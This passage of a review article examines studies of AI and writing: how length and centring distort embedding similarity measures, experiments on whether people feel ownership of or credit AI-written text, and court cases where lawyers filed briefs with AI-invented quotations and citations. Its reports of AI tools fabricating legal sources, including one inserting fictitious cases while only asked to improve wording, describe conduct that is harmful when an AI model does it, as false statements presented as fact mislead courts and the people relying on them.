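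AI might have made the answers longer, if people pasted in chatbot text or took short, easy questions to ChatGPT instead. But an increase in length is different from people giving the same answers.

### Which studies are at risk

Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies that used embeddings to measure homogenisation or diversity. They rated how exposed each study was to this problem, based on its model and design. The table shows how many they rated at medium risk or higher.

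| Embedding model | Compares groups at one time | Compares different periods |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained to compare texts | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Commercial embedding service | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Trained to compare sentences | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Other or unclear | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

Liu and Shu rate 6 of the 12 studies that compare periods as at risk, compared with 4 of the 19 that compare groups. The six include studies of online petitions, product reviews and college admissions essays. As far as Liu and Shu could verify, none of the 12 adjusted its similarity scores for length. The ratings are their own judgement, and a study at risk may still be right, but only a reanalysis of its data can show whether it is.

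Most of the experiments described earlier allow a safer comparison, because people with and without AI did the same writing task at the same time, often within a word limit. Random assignment doesn't guarantee texts of equal length, though, since AI can make people write more.

### How a common correction reversed a real effect

Liu and Shu could check their methods on Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, where the effect is probably real because chance decided which writers could request AI ideas. Under all three models, the average ordinary cosine similarity between pairs of stories was 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations higher when writers were offered one AI idea than when they had no AI. Stories by writers with AI ideas were also 10% to 17% longer. Controlling for length under DeBERTa reduced the estimate based on each story's similarity to its group to 0.21, which was no longer quite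 significant (p = 0.06), so length may explain some of the effect under that model.

Researchers often try to improve cosine similarity by centring. They subtract the average embedding of all the texts from each one, which removes what the texts have in common. They then rescale each result to length one, so that only its direction counts. When Liu and Shu did this to the stories, the effect reversed, and stories by writers with one AI idea appeared more varied than stories written without AI, by 0.39 standard deviations under BGE, 0.30 under DeBERTa and 0.23 under mpnet.

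A small map shows how this can happen. Each pair of numbers is a story's position, centred so that the average of all the stories is at (0, 0).

| | First story | Second story | Distance between them | Distance of each from (0, 0) | Distance between them after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | (4, 3) | (4, −3) | 6 | 5 | 6 / 5 = 1.20 |
| One AI idea | (−2, 2) | (−2, −2) | 4 | 2.83 | 4 / 2.83 = 1.41 |

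A second AI group, offered five ideas, has two stories in the same positions as the one-idea group. The average of all six positions is then (0, 0), as it should be.

Before rescaling, the two stories from the one-idea group are closer together than the two written without AI. But they are also closer to the overall average, so rescaling stretches the differences between them more. The stories written without AI both lie far to the right, and after rescaling they point in fairly similar directions. Their cosine similarity is 0.28, compared with 0 for the one-idea stories, so the method makes the more uniform pair appear more varied.

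The real stories had the same arrangement. About two-thirds came from writers with access to AI ideas, which pulled the overall average towards those groups, and their stories lay closer to it. Rescaling caused the reversal. Subtracting the average did not, because it moves every story by the same amount. Liu and Shu therefore recommend measuring each text's squared distance from the average of its own group, without rescaling, among texts of similar length. By this measure, the AI-assisted stories were again more alike, by 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations.

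### Length, topic and authors in the scientific papers

The CHI study largely avoids the length problem. It doesn't use embeddings, and Kosch and colleagues cut papers to a fixed length before counting shared phrases. They also divided the papers from 2021 to 2026 into four groups by length, and word length rose by 0.25 to 0.29 letters in each group. But CHI replaced its page limits with a word limit in 2021, the same year as some of the estimated breaks. Authors with more room may write differently, even if their papers don't get longer.

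The copyright notice on every paper nearly produced another false trend in the study, because the software sometimes extracted it along with the main text. In a sample of 25 papers from the 2020 conference, the most widely shared phrases came from the notice and appeared in 20 papers. In 2019, only 6% of papers still contained the notice after extraction. The measure mostly reflected how the publisher laid out the first page until Kosch and colleagues removed the notice.

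The Web of Science study compares periods, and Liu and Shu found half the studies with this kind of design at risk. A placebo test that swaps each abstract for another of equal length would make the result more convincing, since a change in journals' word limits could shift the scores. If the researchers used full texts, they would also need to remove headers and licence notices.

Changes in topic are harder to account for. On Reddit, Liu and Shu found that comments across different threads became more alike in the week of a major political event and the week after, but that the effect was gone by the sixth week. Once they removed the main shared topic, the remaining similarity did not rise. The largest jump on r/AskALiberal came in the week of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel. In a simple comparison of text from before and after ChatGPT, that jump would count as evidence of an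 effect of AI.

Scientific abstracts will also become more similar in content if thousands of researchers start writing about language models, even if none of them writes with AI. At CHI, shared phrases still rose after Kosch and colleagues removed every phrase with AI vocabulary, so a change in topic is a less likely explanation there. They also trained a classifier to tell apart papers from 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 using only words such as "of", "while" and "this". Given one paper from each period, it ranks them correctly 86% of the time, compared with 58% for a similar test around 2014. So the style did change, but these words still depend somewhat on topic. For example, an interview study and a report on a new device use "we" and "were" differently.

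The mix of authors also changes. CHI published 746 papers in 2021 and 1,703 in 2026, and Kosch and colleagues did not compare papers by the same authors over time. On r/AskConservatives, people who first commented after December 2022 wrote 73% of the comments from then on. Their comments were slightly more alike than those of established users, so newcomers can raise similarity even if no one changes how they write.

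### What more papers per author can mean

The rise in papers per author in Web of Science also has more than one possible explanation. If three people each write one paper alone, they have one paper each. If they put all three names on all three papers, they have three each without producing any more. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) finds that, adjusted for the growing number of co-authors, output per author has fallen.

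AI may still have helped some researchers publish more. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares social and behavioural scientists whose papers show signs of AI writing with similar researchers whose papers don't. By 2025, AI-assisted writing was associated with about 0.46 extra papers a year, compared with a sample average of 0.64 in 2022. The average standing of the journals hardly changed. But as in Kusumegi and colleagues' study of preprints, detecting AI use only from finished papers may exaggerate the link.

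Higher output alone could make papers more alike. A researcher who divides one project into two papers will repeat the background and methods, with or without AI. Such pairs barely affect the average similarity of 400,000 papers, because almost all pairs have different authors. They affect the result much more if a study compares each paper with the papers most similar to it or with others by the same author. On Reddit, pairs of comments from the same thread made up less than 0.6% of all pairs, but they were about twice as similar as unrelated ones. Most of the fall in similarity among conservatives before 2023 happened because a few busy threads and frequent posters came to account for a smaller share of the comments.

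### How common AI text would have to be

A text's publication date is a poor substitute for knowing whether its author used AI. *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (李, 2026) reports on a study of more than 226,000 US doctoral theses in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. An AI detector flagged only 1.7% of their abstracts in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, compared with 18.8% in 2025 and 29.4% in the first five months of 2026.

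This makes a sudden jump in average similarity hard to attribute to AI. If a share $s$ of texts involves AI, the average similarity of the whole collection is

$$h = (1-s)^2\,h_{HH} + 2s(1-s)\,h_{HA} + s^2\,h_{AA}$$

where $h_{HH}$ is the average similarity between two human texts, $h_{AA}$ between two AI texts and $h_{HA}$ between one of each. Suppose two AI texts are 0.06 more alike than other pairs, which is about the rise that Agarwal and colleagues found between Indian and American essays. With the shares from the theses, the collection's average would have risen by 0.00002 in 2023, 0.002 in 2025 and 0.005 in 2026.

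The increase would be larger if AI text also resembled human text more than human texts resemble each other. If the difference for these mixed pairs were 0.03, the 2026 figure would be about 0.018. In either case, a real effect could barely show in a field's average for years after ChatGPT's release, and a small change in length could easily hide it or produce a similar change. The CHI study's failure to find a clear rise is therefore weak evidence that AI has no effect on the papers whose authors use it heavily.

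The detection software probably also missed much of the lighter editing, since it rated about 90% of the flagged thesis abstracts as entirely AI-generated. An alternative is to count words that AI models overuse. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) tracks 12 such words across six databases, including Web of Science. But these words go out of fashion, so a count of "delve" alone would suggest that CHI authors had stopped using AI. Its frequency rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Over the same years, "underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 0.83 and then 1.23.

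### What would identify the effect of AI

Comparing AI users with non-users is better than comparing years, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Among doctoral graduates with a first degree from the US, those with AI-written abstracts were 17% less likely to go into academic jobs, according to 李. Daniel Gross, an economist who worked on the thesis study, suggests that students who plan to leave academia may be more willing to use AI because they don't expect anyone to judge them by their thesis. Those students might also have written more conventional abstracts without AI.

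Following the same authors over time removes fixed differences between people, which can change the results. In *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026), which covers 13,847 articles, the novelty of abstracts fell after 2022 for first authors at institutions in countries where English isn't dominant, relative to those in English-speaking countries. In a smaller sample that followed the same authors, the difference was smaller and too imprecise to rule out chance. Authors in both groups could use ChatGPT, so the comparison shows at most a difference between the groups, and the paper doesn't present it as an effect of AI.

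Randomly assigning access to AI would be much more informative. A company that runs many discussion forums could add a writing assistant to half of them, chosen at random, and compare similarity within each forum over the same months. National news would reach both halves, so it would be unlikely to explain a difference between them. The company should assign whole forums instead of individual users, because people imitate each other, and an assistant used by half a forum could change how the other half writes. The number of forums would matter more than the number of comments, since even ten million comments from two forums would allow only one comparison between a forum with the assistant and a forum without it.

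If a company introduces an assistant gradually, researchers could use the forums that don't have it yet as a comparison group. This works only if the similarity of posts was following the same trend in both groups beforehand and the company didn't start with forums that were already changing.

Even in a randomised study, comparing texts of equal length could bring back some of the selection bias that random assignment had removed. If the assistant turns careless people's one-line comments into full paragraphs, the long comments on forums with AI will come from a different mix of people than the long comments elsewhere. Researchers could limit this bias by setting the same word range for everyone in advance, or by reporting results both with and without adjusting for length.

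## Feeling like the owner and being named as author

In the 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, people who started from an AI draft felt much less ownership of their text and were somewhat less willing to take responsibility for it. Other experiments have examined ownership more closely, and some have tested ways to restore it. If people are more willing to take responsibility for texts that feel like theirs, these methods should also increase that willingness, but showing this would require separate evidence.

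### Signing a postcard that AI wrote

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) compared whether people feel they own AI-written text with whom they name as its author. In July 2022, they asked 30 people to produce four postcards to a friend, as if they were visiting New York. Participants wrote one card themselves, and GPT-3 wrote the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one, chose another from three options, and had to accept the last unchanged. They uploaded each card to a blog-style website, where they could type anything into the author field. They also marked who each text should belong to on a scale from "me" to "AI".

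Participants tended to say that the three AI cards should belong to the AI, and their ratings for each differed significantly from those for the card they had written themselves (p < 0.001). Yet on each AI card, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI as an author, and most of the others signed with their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this gap the AI Ghostwriter Effect.

Being able to edit a card made people feel more in control of it, but didn't significantly change whose text they thought it was. Training the model on a participant's own writing had no detectable effect on this either. Everyone believed the model had learned their style, but it had done so for only half of them. With 15 people in each half, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

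In December 2022, the researchers ran a second study with 96 people. Each received two AI-written postcards that they couldn't edit. The researchers told participants that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the other. This time, participants chose the author from a list that included "AI", "GPT-3", "Human", "Sasha" and their own name.

| Author named on the card | Card said to be by AI | Card said to be by Sasha |
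|---|---|---|
| Ghostwriter named | 71 (74%) | 79 (82%) |
| Ghostwriter left out | 25 (26%) | 17 (18%) |

When the AI was on the list, about three-quarters of people credited it, compared with less than a quarter in the first study. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from giving people an empty author field, with no reminder that they could name an AI. The second study also differed in openly calling the AI a ghostwriter and using only cards that participants had no hand in. Even so, a quarter of its participants left the AI out.

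Draxler and colleagues also conclude that people credit a human ghostwriter more often than an AI, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They used McNemar's test, which considers only the people who credited one ghostwriter and not the other. If $b$ people credited only Sasha and $c$ credited only the AI, the test statistic in its simplest form is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

In the table, $b - c = 79 - 71 = 8$, so at least eight people treated the two cards differently and the statistic is at most 64/8 = 8. The paper reports 31.92, which these counts can't produce. The difference would be significant at the 5% level only if at most 16 people treated the cards differently, and the published counts don't show how many did.

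Participants felt slightly more ownership of the card when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought Sasha had (0.21 standard deviations, p = 0.043). This fits the idea that people see AI as a tool and a ghostwriter as another person with a claim to the text.

People who felt that the AI owned the text were more likely to name it as author, but the correlation was weak (0.24). It was about the same for Sasha (0.26).

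A postcard is also an odd test of authorship, because the name on it normally tells the reader who is sending it. Nobody thinks that a person who signs a printed birthday card is claiming to have written the verse. People might be more careful with the byline of an article or a report.

### Why people left the AI out

In the first study, 17 of the 30 participants thought people shouldn't have to label texts written with AI. Some called the AI a tool, and one participant in the second study compared it to Word or Google Docs, which nobody credits. Others pointed out that human ghostwriters had always worked without credit. Some expected the label to hurt them, because a friend might be offended that they "couldn't be bothered" to write.

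In the second study, 59 of the 96 participants thought labelling should be mandatory for AI help, and 63 thought so for human help. Many gave honesty as a reason, and one participant in the first study said that leaving the AI out "feels a bit like cheating". The reasons for crediting Sasha, the human ghostwriter, were more personal, since a person could feel hurt or have a right to the work.

Draxler and colleagues' main measures don't include responsibility, but some of the reasons participants gave relate to it. One participant saw no need for a label if the user checks the AI's text before sending it. This person would apparently accept a duty to check the text without disclosing the AI's role. Another wanted a label so that readers would understand when something "doesn't really make sense", which makes the label partly an excuse for errors in advance.

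A writer who leaves the AI out of the byline is, if anything, more accountable for errors, because readers who find a mistake have nobody else to blame. Naming the AI is more honest about how the text was written, but it can also be a way of shifting the blame.

### Longer prompts

Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, tested whether people feel more ownership when they write longer prompts. In their first experiment, 31 people each produced four stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. They wrote one story alone. For each of the others, they wrote a prompt of a set length, which GPT-3.5 Turbo turned into a story they couldn't edit. The ownership score averages the same four ratings that Zhang and colleagues later used, including one of how responsible people felt.

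| Measure (average) | 3-word prompt | 50–100 words | 150–200 words | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words written | 3 | 67 | 160 | 171 |
| Minutes spent writing | 5.3 | 3.9 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Similarity of prompt and story (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Ownership (1 to 7) | 1.80 | 3.90 | 4.57 | 6.29 |

Lengthening the prompt from three words to 67 raised writers' sense of ownership by 2.1 points, but the next 93 words added only 0.67. The longest prompts, at 160 words, closed 62% of the gap in ownership between a three-word prompt and writing alone, but they took nearly as long as writing the story and were about as demanding. A prompt of 50 to 100 words seems to offer a better balance between ownership and effort.

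A second experiment with 34 new people required even longer prompts. Ownership stayed at 4.5 to 4.7 whether the minimum prompt length was 150, 175 or 200 words, compared with 6.19 for stories written alone. One likely reason is that the AI still reworded everything. Longer prompts didn't make the stories resemble the prompts more closely, and neither did giving the same prompts to newer GPT-4 models. People might feel more ownership if they could revise the AI's text, but the experiment didn't allow it.

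### Making short prompts harder to send

Few people will write 150-word prompts just because a researcher tells them to, so Joshi and Vogel tested a subtler way to encourage longer prompts. In a third experiment, they randomly assigned 156 people to different versions of a chat window. In one version, people had to hold down the submit button for up to 20 seconds, and the wait was shorter for longer prompts. Prompts averaged 77 words with this delay and 35 with a normal button. A delay of up to 60 seconds worked no better. The researchers didn't measure ownership in this experiment, although they write in the paper's conclusion that the delay can increase it.

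Joshi and Vogel (2026) tested that claim in a follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*. In the first experiment, 29 people wrote prompts with a normal button, a button they had to hold, and a slider they had to move up and down as many as 225 times. In the second, 30 others used the same three versions, but the software also suggested ways to expand the prompt, such as a question about how the characters' relationship affects the story. The table gives medians, with ownership on a scale from 0 to 100.

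| Measure | Normal button | Hold the button | Move the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in prompt | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| Ownership | 28 | 41 | 48 |
| Words in prompt, with AI suggestions | 19 | 155 | 151 |
| Ownership, with AI suggestions | 40 | 59 | 49 |

Both obstacles significantly raised people's sense of ownership in both experiments. But everyone used the normal button first, so some of the gain could come from getting used to the task. People also found the obstacles more frustrating in the first experiment. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot is unlikely to add a slider that needs 225 strokes.

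When there was an obstacle, the AI suggestions made the typical prompt more than 100 words longer but did not significantly increase people's sense of ownership. Each experiment had about 30 people, so it could have missed a moderate gain. Still, the slider results are striking because prompts tripled in length while ownership hardly changed. Answering the AI's questions may feel less like having one's own ideas.

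Feelings of ownership correlated more strongly with mental demand (0.50 in the first experiment) than with prompt length (0.28). One participant felt closer to the story after using the slider "since I sort of had to work for it". Moving a slider adds nothing to a story, so people can apparently feel more ownership of a text without contributing more to it.

### Suggestions in the writer's own style

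Zhang and colleagues tried to restore writers' sense of ownership by making the AI sound like them. Half of the 176 participants submitted a writing sample, and GPT-4o identified five features of their style to guide its suggestions. Everyone wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI acting as a writing coach.

The paper reports that personalisation raised ownership by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale. That figure averages all three tasks, including the email, where there were no suggestions to personalise. The difference was 0.10 points for the email, 0.34 for the proposal and 0.86 for the cover letter, and only the last was significant (p = 0.002). Personalisation seems to have helped a good deal with the cover letter and perhaps a little with the proposal. Without personalisation, Emma's coaching did not prevent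 the drop in ownership.

Style may not be the only cause, because people who had provided a writing sample knew that the AI could draw on it, while the others had no reason to think it had any of their writing. Draxler and colleagues avoided this problem by telling everyone that the model was personalised, and they found no effect of real personalisation. Their study was much smaller and used an older model, so it doesn't rule out an effect.

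Zhang and colleagues go on to recommend five design patterns for preserving authorship:

- The AI makes suggestions only when the writer asks.
- Each suggestion is no longer than a sentence.
- Suggestions follow the writer's own style.
- The AI acts as a coach who helps with tone and audience.
- AI text stays grey until the writer accepts it.

These ideas are sensible, but the experiment randomised only the personalised style. Requests, short suggestions and grey text were the same in both AI tasks, and the coach appeared only in the cover letter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test each pattern separately. Ownership still fell by about a point or slightly less with the other features in place, and the study can't show whether it would have fallen further without them.

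The AI can also comment on a draft without writing any of it. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared a chat window with a tool that attaches AI comments to the relevant passages. Writers who used the attached comments made more targeted revisions and reported more control and ownership, though the tool took more mental effort.

### Remembering one's own essay

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), is the best-known study of how writers relate to AI-assisted essays. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) says that 54 students in that study wrote essays of the kind used in US college admissions tests, with a language model, a search engine or no outside help. *PAUSE* (2026) reports that those who used ChatGPT felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written.

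The groups averaged 18 people, so the size of these differences is very uncertain. Claims about lasting effects have even less support, because only 18 people remained for the last session (*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 2026). *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) argues for interpreting the study more conservatively.

The recall result is plausible, since people remember little of a text they have only skimmed. Recall may also matter more for responsibility than feeling like the owner does. A student who can't remember what her essay claims will struggle to defend it or spot a mistake in it, even if she is willing to take the blame.

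### Does ownership lead to responsibility?

Psychologists have long argued that people feel more responsible for things that feel like theirs. The experiments on co-writing only partly support this, because few measured responsibility separately from ownership.

| Study | Measure of responsibility | Ways to raise ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Willingness to take responsibility for four kinds of fault, rated separately from ownership | None, but compared drafting with editing |
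| Joshi and Vogel, both papers | Felt responsibility, as a quarter of the ownership score | Longer prompts, obstacles to short ones |
| Zhang and colleagues | Felt responsibility, as a quarter of the ownership score | Personal style, coaching |
| Draxler and colleagues | Not among the main measures | More say over the text, personalisation |

The published figures still allow a rough inference about felt responsibility. Joshi and Vogel report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of ratings rise and fall together. For four ratings it is

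$$\alpha = \frac{4}{3}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of each rating and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of their sum. If felt responsibility had been unrelated to the other three ratings, alpha could not have exceeded 0.89, even with those three in perfect agreement. Joshi and Vogel found 0.96 and 0.92 in their two 2024 experiments on ownership, and 0.94 in the first experiment of the follow-up.

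People who felt more ownership of a story therefore usually felt more responsible for it. This may be partly because some people give high ratings to everything. But in the first experiment, prompt length affected the overall score so much that longer prompts probably made people feel more responsible too.

It's less clear what participants meant by "responsible". When Zhang and colleagues asked how responsible people felt for the text they wrote, participants may have meant how much of it was their doing or how far they would answer for it. Someone who typed three nouns can truthfully say the story was hardly her doing and still agree she should apologise if it turned out to be copied. Li and colleagues asked directly about accepting responsibility under criticism, which fell much less than ownership did.

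A strong sense of ownership might even make people worse at dealing with errors. Joshi and Vogel cite research in which people writing in groups became territorial about their text. A writer attached to a paragraph may defend a mistake that she would correct at once in someone else's.

Why ownership rises probably matters more than how much it rises. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) interviewed 18 creative writers and found that they based ownership on a text's style, its ideas or the effort they had put in. The slider mostly adds effort, which doesn't make a text more accurate. Personalisation changes the style and, in Zhang and colleagues' study, also increased the share of AI text in the final draft by about five percentage points. Writers may be less likely to question a false claim in the AI's text if it sounds like something they would say.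 Some of the ordinary suggestions for cover letters were more boastful than the applicant's own text supported, and an applicant may have to justify such claims in an interview.

Longer prompts are more promising because they can add content. An employee who lists the facts for a report in her prompt knows where they came from and can check the AI's version against her list. She can therefore vouch for the report with better reason, whether or not it feels like hers. However, Joshi and Vogel tested only fiction, which had few facts to get wrong.

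None of these experiments shows that a method for raising ownership also makes people more willing to answer for errors. The closest evidence is a study by Wasi and colleagues, cited by Lou and colleagues, in which people felt more accountable when they edited the AI's suggestions or used only some of them. Editing could have caused this, but people who already feel accountable may also edit more.

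In a better test, researchers would randomly assign people to write short or detailed prompts for a factual article, then plant a few errors in the AI's drafts. They could count how many errors each writer caught, then point out one the writer had missed and let the writer choose between giving up part of the fee and blaming the AI. If detailed prompts made writers feel more ownership but didn't change that choice, increasing ownership would be a poor way to get writers to take responsibility for what they publish.

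## False statements and invented citations in AI-assisted documents

In the experiments on responsibility, people rated how they would respond to hypothetical criticism. An author who accepts responsibility for a real error can lose money, a job or a reputation, and denying responsibility can make the losses greater. The best-documented incidents come from court filings, because opposing lawyers have a reason to check citations, judges can question the author under oath, and the rulings are public.

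Most of these incidents involve hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI model presents as fact. In a well-known New York case from 2023, a brief cited seven court decisions that didn't exist. In the federal appeals court ruling *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) notes that the hallucinations are now often false quotations from real decisions. These are harder to catch because a quick search confirms that the decision exists.

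### A government lawyer's unchecked brief

In December 2025, Rudy Renfer, a lawyer for the US government, filed a brief in a dispute over which medications a military health programme covers. The order in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, lists the brief's invented quotations and false descriptions of three real decisions. Renfer also cited page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295. He hadn't checked the quotations, and the plaintiff pointed out the errors.

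Renfer first told the court that the errors were clerical and that he had filed an unfinished draft by accident. At a hearing in March 2026, he read a statement taking "full responsibility" for not making sure the checks had been done. Neither explanation mentioned AI, and he didn't admit using it until the judge went through the errors with him. He then testified that he had saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. The judge didn't believe this, because Renfer still had more than a week before the deadline.

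Someone can therefore say they accept responsibility for an error while hiding how it happened. Renfer's statement would probably have counted as full agreement on the five-point scale in Li and colleagues' experiment.

The court publicly reprimanded him. It imposed no fine, partly because he had already lost his job.

The judge also found that Renfer had "knowingly" submitted false material. This stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, since the evidence shows that he chose to use AI and didn't check its text, not that he knew the quotations were false. But the judge's reasoning makes sense as a rule about responsibility, because lawyers can now foresee that AI may invent legal sources. If failing to check were an excuse, they could escape blame by checking less.

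The legal arguments in the brief were valid, so the court relied on its general power to punish abuse of the judicial process instead of Rule 11, under which lawyers certify that their legal arguments have a proper basis. A false quotation does harm even when it supports a correct argument, because the other side and the judge have to spend time discovering that it is false.

### Invented quotations blamed on public databases

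In the case that Elrod decided with two other judges, the lawyer Heather Hersh was the only person to sign a brief containing 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. When the court asked how she had verified them, she wrote that she had relied on publicly available versions of the decisions.

The judges asked which versions she meant, and she named six sources. Google Scholar has no case summaries that could have misled her. The judges read the summaries on three other sites and found none of the quotations. The remaining two were AI products. Two of the misstatements also concerned events in the lawsuit itself, so they could not have come from a database of past decisions.

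Hersh didn't admit using AI until the court asked about it directly. She said it had helped her organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief and that she hadn't checked it. They ordered her to pay $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been smaller if she had accepted responsibility. A judge in an earlier case had found her conduct reckless, so she was less likely to receive only a warning.

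Using AI only for editing would not have excused the errors. In another case, a lawyer told the court he had used Microsoft Copilot only to improve the wording of a filing and hadn't known that it had inserted cases, which turned out to be fictitious. He acknowledged he should have reviewed the final version.

### A law firm whose checks failed

In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told a New York bankruptcy court that one of its emergency motions contained AI hallucinations. Its letter in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026) says that another firm had pointed out the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell requires its lawyers to complete two training modules before they can use AI, and tells them in the training to "trust nothing and verify everything". Whoever prepared the motion hadn't followed the firm's policy, and a separate review of citations had missed the false ones.

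Andrew Dietderich, the lawyer who signed the letter, took responsibility, apologised to the court and the other firm, and promised a corrected motion that day. He didn't blame the software or a named colleague, but he spent much of the letter describing how rigorous the firm's policies were, which partly shifts attention from the firm to the unnamed people who ignored them.

Two checks should catch more errors than one. If the writer and a reviewer each miss one error in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one error in a hundred gets past both. But a reviewer who assumes that the writer has already verified the citations may look less closely, even when the writer hasn't checked them.

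The letter also shows that people make many errors without AI. It corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion and another 21 in other filings in the same case. The firm doesn't believe that AI caused the errors in the other filings, which are mostly wrong cross-references and wording mistakes. Some errors in the motion also seem to have been manual. A wrong page number is less serious than an invented quotation, but any claim that AI makes documents less accurate needs a comparison with documents that people wrote alone.

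### Blaming a draft, a paralegal or a clerk

Others besides Renfer have said that the wrong draft reached the court. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes lawyers who claimed that a law clerk had mistakenly filed an earlier version. The judge said they had "resorted to a blame game" and ordered them and their firms to pay the other side's legal fees. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a federal judge who said that a faulty opinion from the judge's own chambers was an early draft that had skipped the usual review. Such an explanation can be true, but it accounts only for why nobody caught the errors, not for how they got into the draft.

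A corrected document can still contain errors. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) reports that a lawyer blamed a paralegal's review for false citations and quotations, then filed a "corrected" brief that removed quotation marks but left false statements about the law in place.

Judges have often been more lenient with lawyers who admit their mistakes. The order about Renfer mentions a public defender who reported AI errors on her own initiative and was allowed to file a corrected document. In Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but didn't sanction the one who took responsibility even though he had received the filing at the last minute. By contrast, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a lawyer who lost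 his case over false citations and then had to pay nearly $39,000. The judge said the lawyer had given those who uncovered his use of AI the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money.

These cases differ in more than candour, so the gap between the penalties doesn't show how much an admission reduces a penalty. But lawyers clearly have a reason to admit fault once they are caught. In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), a lawyer who hadn't fully verified his citations proposed a $1,000 penalty for himself, pointing to his remorse and quick correction. His remorse may well have been sincere, but his statement doesn't show what he would have said if accepting responsibility had carried no advantage.

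### Why incidents cannot show how often authors refuse responsibility

The largest collection of these incidents is a database by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. Vaquill (2026), a company blog about legal risk, reports that the database contained 2,184 court decisions on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. As Charlotin explains, it doesn't cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. It therefore can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain errors.

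Counts over time are also hard to interpret. Law360 Canada (2026) found seven Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious citations in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026, a rate of about 125 a year. The increase may be partly due to more lawyers using AI, but judges and opponents have also learned to look for its mistakes. In 29 of the 111 decisions, the court neither found nor presumed that AI was involved.

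Measuring how often authors refuse responsibility is even harder. If a writer finds an invented source before filing, there is no incident. A writer who promptly admits an error may get a short note or a chance to correct it, while one who denies it at length gives the judge more to investigate and write about.

Suppose 1,000 lawyers file briefs with invented quotations, and 200 of them deny responsibility while the rest admit it. If 60% of the denials lead to a published decision but only 15% of the admissions do, there will be 120 decisions about each group. A researcher who reads all 240 will find that half the lawyers in them denied responsibility, although only a fifth of the 1,000 did. Published decisions could instead understate the share of denials if people who deny responsibility are better at avoiding detection.

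A court could get a better estimate by choosing filings at random, checking every citation and asking the authors about any errors. Their answers would partly reflect the penalties they expected, but the checks would show how often both the author and the opponent miss false citations.

### The duty of the person who signs

US courts have mostly applied their existing rules to AI errors. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that sanctioned Hersh, considered a new rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its text for accuracy. Many of the 13 people who commented argued that lawyers already had a duty to submit accurate information. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead.

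Other courts have been more explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions that one state changed its court rules to require filers to certify that their legal sources exist and their citations are accurate. This wording covers all false citations, so nobody has to establish whether AI produced them. A certificate may remind a careless lawyer to check, but it gives an honest lawyer no new duty, and lawyers can end up signing it as a formality. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers had already received much stronger instructions than this.

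Specialised software doesn't remove the need to check. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. At the lower rate, and if errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions has a chance of about

$$1 - 0.83^{10} \approx 84\%$$

of getting at least one answer with a hallucination. Newer tools may do better, but even a much lower rate adds up over a long brief.

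In science, too, human authors are responsible for everything in a paper, including what AI wrote. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI tools can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. Scientists who use these tools have a duty to oversee them, disclose what they contributed without listing them as authors, and answer questions from other scientists and the public.

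### When checking the text is not enough

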